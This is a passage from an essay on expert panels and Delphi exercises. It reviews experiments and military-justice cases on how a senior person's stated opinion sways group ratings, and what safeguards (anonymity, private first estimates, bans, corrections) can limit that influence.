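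Other evidence is more favourable to letting people influence each other. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, asked students to estimate quantities such as the height of the world's tallest building. Some students then had 90 seconds to discuss each question online in groups of eight to ten before estimating again in private. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who answered twice without discussion did not improve significantly on any question.

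That comparison concerns individual estimates, which can improve even when the average gets worse. The students also exchanged reasons and facts, but the formula includes only the senior person's number. If the head points out that the proposal's main experiment has already failed elsewhere, members can correct their own errors, and *s* falls.

### Do members change their minds for the better?

Whether panel members become more accurate when they revise their answers depends on who revises and what they have seen. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) gave 252 people recruited online ten yes-or-no questions about forthcoming events, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. After answering each question, participants saw 6 to 18 answers that other people had given earlier, with reasons. The researchers arranged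 for two-thirds of these to disagree with the participant's own answer, which the participant could then change.

Participants changed few of their answers, only slightly more than one in ten even in the conditions with the most changes. Changes from wrong to right were about as common as changes from right to wrong, so accuracy did not improve overall. On most questions, more people changed to the right answer than to the wrong one, but on one question many more changed to the wrong answer.

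This result is weaker evidence about Delphi feedback than it seems. Real feedback is useful partly because the majority is often right. Here, participants saw a correct majority when their own answer was wrong and an incorrect one when it was right. The size of the majority therefore gave them no information about the answer, and only the reasons could help.

The reasons may have helped a little. On eight of the ten questions, most participants were right to begin with. Suppose 70 of 100 people start with the right answer and five of them abandon it, while five of the 30 who are wrong correct themselves. The group's accuracy hasn't changed, but 17% of the people who were wrong changed their answers, compared with 7% of those who were right. This resembles the weak "pull of the true" that Dalkey noticed among students.

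Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed more answers, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more. Willingness to revise is thus a poor measure of whether an exercise is working. No senior person took part, and participants answered only yes or no, so they could not move partway towards another view. The experiment therefore tests the value of revision in general, not deference.

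### Opinions that distract from the evidence

So far, the members' errors have been the same size whether or not they hear from the head. But hearing the head's opinion early could make members study the evidence less, which would make their own ratings less accurate. In the panel of twelve, a weight of 0.25 on an unbiased head is ideal as long as members' typical error stays at 2 points. If that error rises to 2.4 because they read less carefully, the whole benefit disappears.

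Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which each group member has only part of the information, and that part is misleading. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and Candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses. All three judges know A's weaknesses and B's strengths. Each judge also knows a different two of A's strengths and a different two of B's weaknesses. Every judge therefore sees two strengths and three weaknesses for A, against three strengths and two weaknesses for B, and prefers the worse candidate. Averaging their ratings can't help, because they all make the same mistake, so they have to tell each other what they know.

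A meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided among their members than when everyone had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

Learning each other's preferences makes it even harder for group members to find the best option. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) report four experiments on this in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*. In the first three, participants worked alone but received the information that other group members supposedly held. Those who also saw invented preferences for these members were less likely to find the best option, even when one of the invented members preferred it. The researchers traced the effect to participants paying less attention to the information that came after the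 preferences. In two experiments, they ruled out that participants were defending their first choice or had too much to read.

The fourth experiment used real discussions. *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) reports that 180 students, in sixty groups of three, chose among three job candidates. Groups that began by announcing their preferences were much less successful.

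These preferences came from equals, so the experiments don't show whether a senior person's preference would distract people more. The experiments also covered only opinions that people received before the evidence. If the agency head writes between rounds, members may skim their colleagues' written reasons and miss a fact that would have changed their minds.

### Leaders who talk too much

A leader who feels powerful can also stop information from reaching the group. In the first of three studies in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013), 20 student teams, each with a leader, took part in a computer simulation of an Everest climb. The day before, half of the leaders wrote about a time when they had held power over someone, which was meant to make them feel powerful. Teammates estimated that these leaders took up 33% of the talking time, compared with 19% for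 the other leaders. Their teams achieved 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams.

The second study used a murder mystery in which each of a team's three members had some clues the others lacked. Three of twelve teams named the right suspect when the leader felt powerful, compared with nine of twelve when the leader did not. Making a member feel powerful had no significant effect on the team's success unless that member wore a badge marked "LEADER". Tost and colleagues concluded that other members let someone dominate only when that person has a formal position.

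In the third study, teams of four chose a chief financial officer. None of the nine teams whose leaders felt powerful found the best candidate, compared with five of nine teams with ordinary leaders. But when the instructions reminded leaders that everyone had something unique to contribute, 50% to 60% of teams succeeded whether or not the leader felt powerful.

These large effects come from small samples and need independent replication. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding that she committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies.

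Even taken at face value, the studies show harm from how much the leader talked, not from having a leader. All the teams in the first and third studies had one, and in the second, teams with ordinary leaders did at least as well as teams with none. Senior people can also contribute information that others lack. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* reports that leaders, experts and other high-status members mention facts known only to them more often than other members do, perhaps because they have less need to prove their competence by repeating what everyone knows. A written message from the agency head can't use up the panel's talking time, so the team studies are more relevant to panels that meet between rounds.

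### Following the wrong expert

Deference improves accuracy only if members can tell who deserves it. In *The Effects of an Expert on the Small-Group Consensus Process* (Polk, 1991), 110 students in 22 groups of five did an exercise called Lost on the Moon. They ranked pieces of equipment by their usefulness to a stranded crew, and Polk scored each ranking by how far it was from a ranking by NASA experts. Half the groups included an astronomy student as their expert. Members introduced themselves by naming their subject and relevant classes, so the others could work out who the expert was without being told.

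The rankings of the groups with an expert were off by an average of 26.3 points, compared with 28.5 for the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Polk left out one group, whose expert had done very badly on a test of relevant knowledge.

The main reason was that the experts had limited expertise. Only three of the eleven both answered the five most important test questions correctly and had the best individual ranking in their group. Yet nine received their group's highest rating for using expertise to influence others. One expert wore a NASA hat, which may have added to their influence. The expert in the group that Polk left out had the highest ratings for both influence and leadership, and that group made a poor decision. Another expert did well on both measures of knowledge but had little influence.

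This study shows that people will follow someone because of the subject that person studied and a confident manner. It can't show what a real expert would have done for the groups, and its experts had no formal authority. The groups also had less to gain from following their expert than they might have thought, since most produced a better ranking than their best member had alone, and only one did worse than its expert.

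Deferring to whoever decides first can make a group's judgement less accurate. *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* found that in pairs of people making simple visual judgements, the one who needed less evidence tended to decide first and lead the other, which limited the pair's accuracy. Neither outranked the other, but a senior person who is used to deciding quickly could have the same effect.

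### Ratings that have no later answer

Many panels make judgements that no future event will prove right or wrong, such as whether a treatment's benefits justify its side effects or whether malaria research should come before cancer research. The model applies only if there is a correct rating, so organisers must first decide what would make a rating correct.

Part of such a rating may still concern facts. *What do experts know* uses the example of COVID-19 lockdowns. Epidemiologists know how a lockdown affects the spread of the virus, but the decision to impose one also depends on its other effects, including economic costs and harm to people who live alone. Even someone who knew all these effects would have to decide how much each one matters, and expertise in epidemiology doesn't settle that. For a research proposal, members can use the formula to decide how much weight to give the head's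 opinion on whether the project will work, but not on whether its subject deserves the money.

If the exercise is meant to find out what the members themselves value, the correct answer is the average of their sincere ratings, and any deference makes the result less accurate. Suppose twelve members' own priorities average 5 and the head would give an 8. A weight of 0.25 on the head's opinion moves the panel's average to 5.75. That weight was ideal for estimating a fact, but here it produces an error of 0.75 points, regardless of the head's expertise. If the organisers want to know what patients or the public value, even the members' sincere average may be wrong, and the head's opinion improves it only if it is closer to what those people think.

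If the agency's head has the authority to set its priorities, panel members who defer to the head will predict the agency's policy more accurately, but the organisers could have got the same information by asking the head directly.

Some organisers might instead judge a panel by whether a second panel would reach the same result. Deference makes this test misleading. If two panels of twelve from the earlier example rated a proposal without hearing from the head, their means would typically differ by about 0.8 points. If both gave the same head a weight of 0.8, the difference would shrink to about 0.16. The panels would seem five times as consistent, even though each had become less accurate on any question that has a right answer.

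## Which elicitation designs limit a senior person's influence?

The organiser of the nine-member panel can try to block the agency head's opinion, hide who disagrees with it, or collect members' own ratings before it arrives. The opinion can reach the panel through a message, a remark at a meeting, a comment in the feedback, or a preference everyone has known about for years, and none of the three methods works against every route. Researchers have tested most of these safeguards among equals, so we often have to infer how well they would work against a senior person.

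### Anonymity

When Delphi members answer anonymously, a professor's rank can't give their argument extra weight, and nobody can penalize a junior member for their rating. The conference trial supports this, since senior reviewers' scores matched the decisions more often when reviewers could see one another's names.

Hiding panel members' names from one another doesn't hide who signed a message from outside the panel, so all nine members still see the agency head's name on the rating of 8. Anonymity also can't make them forget a preference they knew about before they started. In both cases, though, it should still reduce deference that comes from fear.

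Anonymity can also fail within the panel. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, an editorial about research in critical care, warn that members of an anonymous panel may still defer to authority if they can see one another's institutions. If only one member works at the national referral hospital, labelling a comment with the hospital's name effectively identifies its writer. Even when several members work there, the name may lend prestige to all their comments. The warning is plausible, but the editorial offers no experimental evidence for it. In the medical grant competition, the label on the invented scores made no difference, but that label named a research field, not a famous hospital.

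The organiser can remove affiliations from the feedback, but members then know less about each commenter's expertise. A pharmacologist's comment about drug doses, for example, deserves more attention than a surgeon's. One compromise is to give the commenter's profession but not their employer.

A more general drawback of anonymity is that nobody has to answer for the result. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique written at RAND itself, complained that members can blame nameless colleagues for any finding they dislike, while the organiser can present the finding as the group's rather than their own. Publishing members' names and interests partly meets this objection, as long as the record of who gave which rating stays secret. Someone who doesn't report to the agency head should hold that record.

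### Unattributed scores in a meeting

Panels that meet in person can still hide who gave which score. In the nominal group technique, people write down their ideas alone, present them in turn, discuss them, and then rate them privately. Four assessment centres described in a personnel journal in 1991 scored candidates in a similar way. Assessors gave scores after each exercise, just before the consensus discussion, and during it, and the group never learned whose score was whose. The researchers found no significant influence of one assessor on another at any centre.

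This fits Lowry's 1992 field experiment, in which seniority could have a disproportionate effect when assessors announced their scores publicly. But the comparison is loose because all four centres hid the names, so their results can't show what the same assessors would have done with names attached.

The centres may also have been too small to reveal any influence, so their finding of "no significant influence" is weak evidence that there was none. In the hypothetical panel, the agency head's name added 0.8 points to ratings with a standard deviation of 2.1. A researcher who compared final ratings with and without the name would need about 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Comparing each person's change between rounds would take fewer people, but an assessment centre with only a few assessors would still be unlikely to detect anything except a very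 large effect.

People can also easily undo unattributed scoring by accident. The senior interviewer in the hiring study argued at length for a 4, so everyone would have known that person's score even if it had been secret. A facilitator can reduce the problem by asking the whole group why a candidate might deserve a low score, without asking who gave one. But the person with the best reason may stay silent to avoid revealing their score.

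Hiding the scores only prevents junior assessors from seeing a superior's score and adjusting their own to match. Everyone in the room still knows who the senior person is and hears what that person says about the candidate.

### Reasons in place of bare scores

Members who see only that the agency head gave a rating of 8 can only decide how far to trust the head. If the head instead tells them that a similar project failed because it couldn't recruit enough patients, they can check whether that is true and whether it applies here. In their principles for running Delphi exercises, Gene Rowe and George Wright recommend circulating members' reasons along with the panel's average. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, likewise conclude from earlier research that feedback probably has to include reasoning to improve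 judgements.

The evidence on sharing reasons is mixed. The students in Dalkey's experiment became no more accurate when they saw reasons, and the online forecasters who read reasons for and against their answers improved little, if at all. Neither experiment compared a senior person's reasons with the same person's score alone, which is the comparison an organiser would find most useful.

The organiser could ask the head for facts but not a rating, check the facts, and circulate them unsigned alongside everyone else's comments. The panel could then benefit from a confidential report that only the head has read. But Sackman warned that an organiser who chooses which comments to circulate can push opinion in any direction, and the experiments with falsified feedback support this. To limit this risk, Nasa and colleagues recommend involving an independent methodologist and setting rules in advance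 for how the questions may change between rounds. Those rules could also cover which comments the organiser may cut.

Deciding whether to show the panel's average as well is harder. In *Group Decision Support*, Hiltz, Johnson and Turoff (1991) asked 24 groups of five professionals and managers to agree by computer conference on the solution to a complex ranking problem. Some groups used software to elect a discussion leader, some periodically saw tables showing each item's average rank and how much the group agreed on it, and others had both tools or neither.

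Groups with an elected leader reached more agreement. In groups without one, the tables increased agreement slightly. But the tables made groups less likely to achieve what Hiltz and colleagues called "collective intelligence", which meant a group ranking better than any member's ranking before the discussion. If the groups were evenly divided, 12 saw the tables and 12 did not, so the size of the harm is very uncertain.

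An updated median can pass on the head's influence to members who ignored the head's message. Withholding all averages would prevent this, but seeing the first-round average reminds members not to give the head's opinion too much weight. The organiser can get most of both benefits by continuing to show the median from before the message, without updating it.

The experiment is less informative about leaders. More agreement doesn't mean that the leaders got their own way, because a leader who keeps the discussion organised can help the group agree on a ranking that the leader didn't favour at first. A leader chosen by the members also has less power over them than a boss does. An organiser worried about the agency head chairing the meeting could let members elect a chair, although they may well elect the most senior person.

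### Discussion between two private estimates

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) combines a discussion with private ratings. Members study the question and answer it alone. They then see one another's answers and discuss their differences with a facilitator, online or in person. Each member gives a second estimate anonymously, and the organisers combine these mathematically without asking the group to agree.

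Hanea and colleagues accept that members are not fully anonymous, since they may reveal their first estimates during discussion, but argue that keeping the second estimate strictly anonymous largely removes the pressure to conform. If the agency head gives an opinion during the discussion, everyone hears it, but the head never finds out who ignored it. Members who found the head persuasive will still change their estimates, and the protocol doesn't prevent this influence if the head spoke before the first estimate.

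The evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 people in groups of about ten answered questions such as whether Turkey would release an imprisoned Kurdish leader before a certain date. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. A person who gives a 70% chance to something that then happens scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. If discussion leads that person to say 80% instead, the score improves to 0.08.

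Most participants' average scores improved after discussion. But no group answered twice without a discussion, and Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that the second attempt alone could explain the improvement. Participants who commented more and shared more sources also had better scores, perhaps because well-informed people have more to share.

In the tournament, participants' answers were about as strongly correlated after the discussion as before it, although a common objection to discussion is that it makes members' errors more alike. Participants did become more confident, but their confidence had little relation to their accuracy.

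No one in these groups had power over the others' careers. The participants ranged from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, and Hanea and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the findings hold where members want status or guard information. A panel that includes its members' boss is one such setting.

A private first estimate protects members only if they make it before seeing other people's, and software can enforce that order. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which groups of analysts build models of cause and effect, and each analyst sees the others' work only after submitting a first attempt. Contributions are anonymous and a facilitator moderates the discussion, to protect groups from people who are more opinionated than knowledgeable. Early results favoured the system as a whole, but it also includes training and modelling tools,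 so the private first attempt may explain only part of those results.

### Conformity without a boss

Sackman thought that Delphi exercises put members under pressure to conform even when everyone was anonymous. Showing members the median in effect tells them the "correct" answer. Often only those far from the median have to justify their answers, and anyone who holds out may put the whole panel through another tedious round.

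Sackman compared this to an experiment from the 1930s in which Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light was moving. The light was fixed but seemed to drift because there was nothing to compare it with. People's estimates differed widely when they were alone and converged over three sessions in which they heard each other's estimates. Sherif could also shift the estimates by having the experimenter, or an authority figure such as a group leader, suggest that they were wrong.

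Members may conform more when they rush. Sackman took part in a Delphi study for Bell Canada, answered its 207 questions as fast as possible, and finished in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds per question, with no confidence in the answers. A member who has spent 19 seconds on an answer has little reason to defend it against the group's median, let alone against the head of the agency. Asking fewer questions and allowing more time is therefore another safeguard, though Sackman noted that longer forms might drive members away.

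Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until researchers had shown that it worked. Much of his criticism can be answered. In the dark-room experiment, the light wasn't moving, so only suggestion could have brought the estimates together. Dalkey's questions, however, had right answers, and suggestion alone doesn't explain the weak "pull of the true" among the students. The comparison with the dark room is more convincing for judgements of value, which have no right answer for members to move towards.

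Conformity also does less damage when nobody is trying to produce agreement. Hanea and colleagues note that Delphi exercises no longer always aim mainly for consensus. Nasa and colleagues argue that organisers should report persistent disagreement as carefully as agreement, because it often shows where the evidence is weakest. An organiser can stop when ratings are stable, whether or not they agree, so dissenters don't prolong the exercise by holding out.

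Sackman concluded that experiments comparing anonymous panels with face-to-face groups had settled nothing, so his critique does not show that a committee would do better. In a 1970 experiment, the groups that met were substantially better at estimating the work needed for a software project. In a 1966 experiment, anonymous panels made better economic forecasts, but Sackman objected that the face-to-face groups had no leader and had to follow an artificial timetable. A neutral and experienced facilitator would have made the comparison fairer, but an agency head who wants a particular result would not be neutral.

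### Forbidding the signal

The organiser could also ask the agency to ban its head from commenting on proposals while the panel is working. American military courts have had a similar rule for decades. At a court-martial, the jury is made up of service members whose careers depend on their superiors. Congress passed the Uniform Code of Military Justice in 1950 partly because people thought commanders' control made trials unfair, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Appellate Court* (2020).

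In the U.S. Code, *Art. 37. Command influence* bars commanders from reprimanding jurors for a verdict or sentence, and bars anyone subject to military law from coercing jurors or trying to sway them by unauthorised means. Superiors also may not consider how someone performed as a juror when they write reports that affect promotion. Superiors may still make general statements about crime that don't call for a particular verdict or sentence.

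Other rules deal with rank inside the jury room. Under FindLaw's *10 U.S.C. § 851*, jurors vote by secret written ballot, and the most junior juror counts the votes before the president of the court checks the count. In *United States v. Truitt*, the judge also instructed the jurors that superior rank must not influence their deliberations or votes. A research agency could similarly ban comments on individual proposals, promise that ratings won't affect future invitations, and keep the ratings secret.

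In May 2013, President Obama, who as commander in chief outranked everyone in the military justice system, said that sexual offenders in the armed forces should be "prosecuted, stripped of their positions, court martialed, fired, dishonorably discharged. Period." The next month, Marcus Fulton, a Navy judge in Hawaii, ruled that two sailors awaiting trial could not receive a dishonourable or bad-conduct discharge even if convicted. According to the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes, Fulton reasoned that the public would connect any such discharge with the one the president had demanded.

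Victor Hansen, a former instructor at the Army's law school, told the newspaper that judges had usually rejected such complaints because a leader's statements lose their influence by the time they reach the lower ranks. Hansen thought a president could condemn sexual assault without harm, but that calling for a specific punishment could sound like an order. By the same reasoning, the agency head could tell every panel that the agency wants more ambitious projects, but not that a particular proposal looks like an 8.

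Another Navy judge, John Maksym, called Fulton's ruling "a nuclear option" and tried something milder in the trial of a chief petty officer, John Averell. He allowed the defence to remove six potential jurors without giving a reason, instead of the usual one. But he excused 12 others for cause, which left ten. If both sides had then used all their challenges, only three would have remained, too few for a trial. The prosecutor argued that the potential jurors either didn't care about the president's comments or would follow only the judge's instructions, and Maksym took back four of the five extra challenges, according to Stars and Stripes' *Military judge reduces challenges to jury in sex assault case* (2013). In a small field, an organiser who replaces every expert who has heard the head's opinion could also run out of experts.

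Stars and Stripes later reported that Averell was found guilty of sexual assault and received a bad-conduct discharge. Nobody knows whether the sentence would have been different if Obama had said nothing.

The rulings in general are also poor evidence of how far a leader's words change judgements. Military courts distinguish actual command influence, which makes a trial unfair, from apparent influence, which would make a well-informed and disinterested observer seriously doubt its fairness. Fulton and Maksym found only apparent influence, as did judges in nearly all of about 60 earlier cases in which Marines complained about remarks by their commandant.

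A senior person's opinion may not determine the result even when it is very public, as the case of Bowe Bergdahl shows. Bergdahl was a soldier whom the Taliban captured after he left his post in Afghanistan. As a candidate, Donald Trump called him a traitor and implied that he should be shot, and as president Trump alluded to those comments while the judge was considering the sentence. The judge gave Bergdahl a dishonourable discharge, which Bergdahl had requested, and no prison time. In 2020 the highest military court held that a president's remarks can break the rules on command influence, but a majority thought that an informed observer would not doubt the fairness of this trial. Two judges strongly disagreed. A federal court threw out the conviction in 2023. *Court overturns 2023 ruling that wiped Bowe Bergdahl’s conviction* (Sampson, 2026) reports that an appeals court restored it this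 September because only military courts had the power to overturn it.

A ban on senior people sharing their opinions works best against messages and remarks made during the exercise. It comes too late for preferences that members already know. Much of what Trump said about Bergdahl, for example, came before he held any office. A ban also needs someone independent to enforce it. A military judge can rule against the commander in chief, but an organiser who works for the agency head may not dare to report a breach.

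### After a message has gone out

In August 2013, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel tried to repair the damage from Obama's remarks with a memo, *From the Secretary of Defense*. He told everyone involved in military trials to use their independent judgement and wrote that there were "no expected or required dispositions, outcomes, or sentences". The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that an appeals court then allowed prosecutors to ask Fulton to reconsider one of the Hawaii rulings in light of the memo.

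An agency head could send the panel a similar correction. It might reassure members who were afraid to disagree, if they believed it. It would do less for members who changed their ratings because they thought the head knew more, since they would still know that the head thought the proposal deserved an 8. No experiment appears to have tested whether such a correction returns a panel's ratings to their original levels.

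The ratings that members gave before the message are therefore safer to rely on. The organiser should save these with their arrival times and publish them next to the later ones. If the agency's head has commented on a proposal, the agency could also base its decision only on the first ratings, as the organisers of the medical grant competition did. However, this would also discard any honest corrections that members made between rounds.

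The organiser should also keep the message, with a record of who received it, when they opened it, and whether the head had already seen the first-round results. Readers of the final report can then judge whether the message looked like information or pressure.

Some members may respond by leaving. Nasa and colleagues note that people who drop out of Delphi exercises may be more inclined to dissent than those who stay. If the three members who rated the proposal 2, 3 and 3 resigned after the message, the average first-round rating would rise from 5 for all nine members to 6.2 for the remaining six, even though nobody had changed their mind. The organiser should therefore compare the two rounds using only the people who answered both, and report the first-round ratings of those who left.

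Asking members whether the message affected them is easy but not very reliable. The journal reviewers and auditors in earlier experiments misjudged how this kind of information affects judgements. Averell's potential jurors also had a reason to call themselves impartial, because they were answering in a courtroom. The organiser will learn more by asking privately, after the last rating, and by starting with factual questions such as when members read the message and what they thought the head wanted. Asking earlier could draw attention to a message that some members had barely noticed.

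A comparison with members who hadn't seen the message is more informative. Suppose five of the nine had opened it before giving their second rating and four had not. If the first group's ratings rose by 1.6 points on average and the second group's by 0.4, the message might account for the 1.2-point difference. With so few people, though, the estimate is very rough. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 2.8. Members who open the head's emails promptly may also care most about the head's opinion. If the field is large enough, a cleaner comparison would be to recruit a few new experts who have not heard about the message and give them the same proposal and the original feedback.

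If everyone on the panel read the head's message at the same time, the organiser can compare proposals instead of people. Suppose the panel is rating 20 proposals, and the average rating of the one the head praised rises more than any other. If the head was equally likely to praise any of the 20, the probability of this happening when the praise had no effect is one in 20. But the head probably chose that proposal for a reason, such as a low first-round rating that was likely to rise anyway. The organiser should therefore compare it mainly with proposals whose first-round ratings had a similar average and spread.
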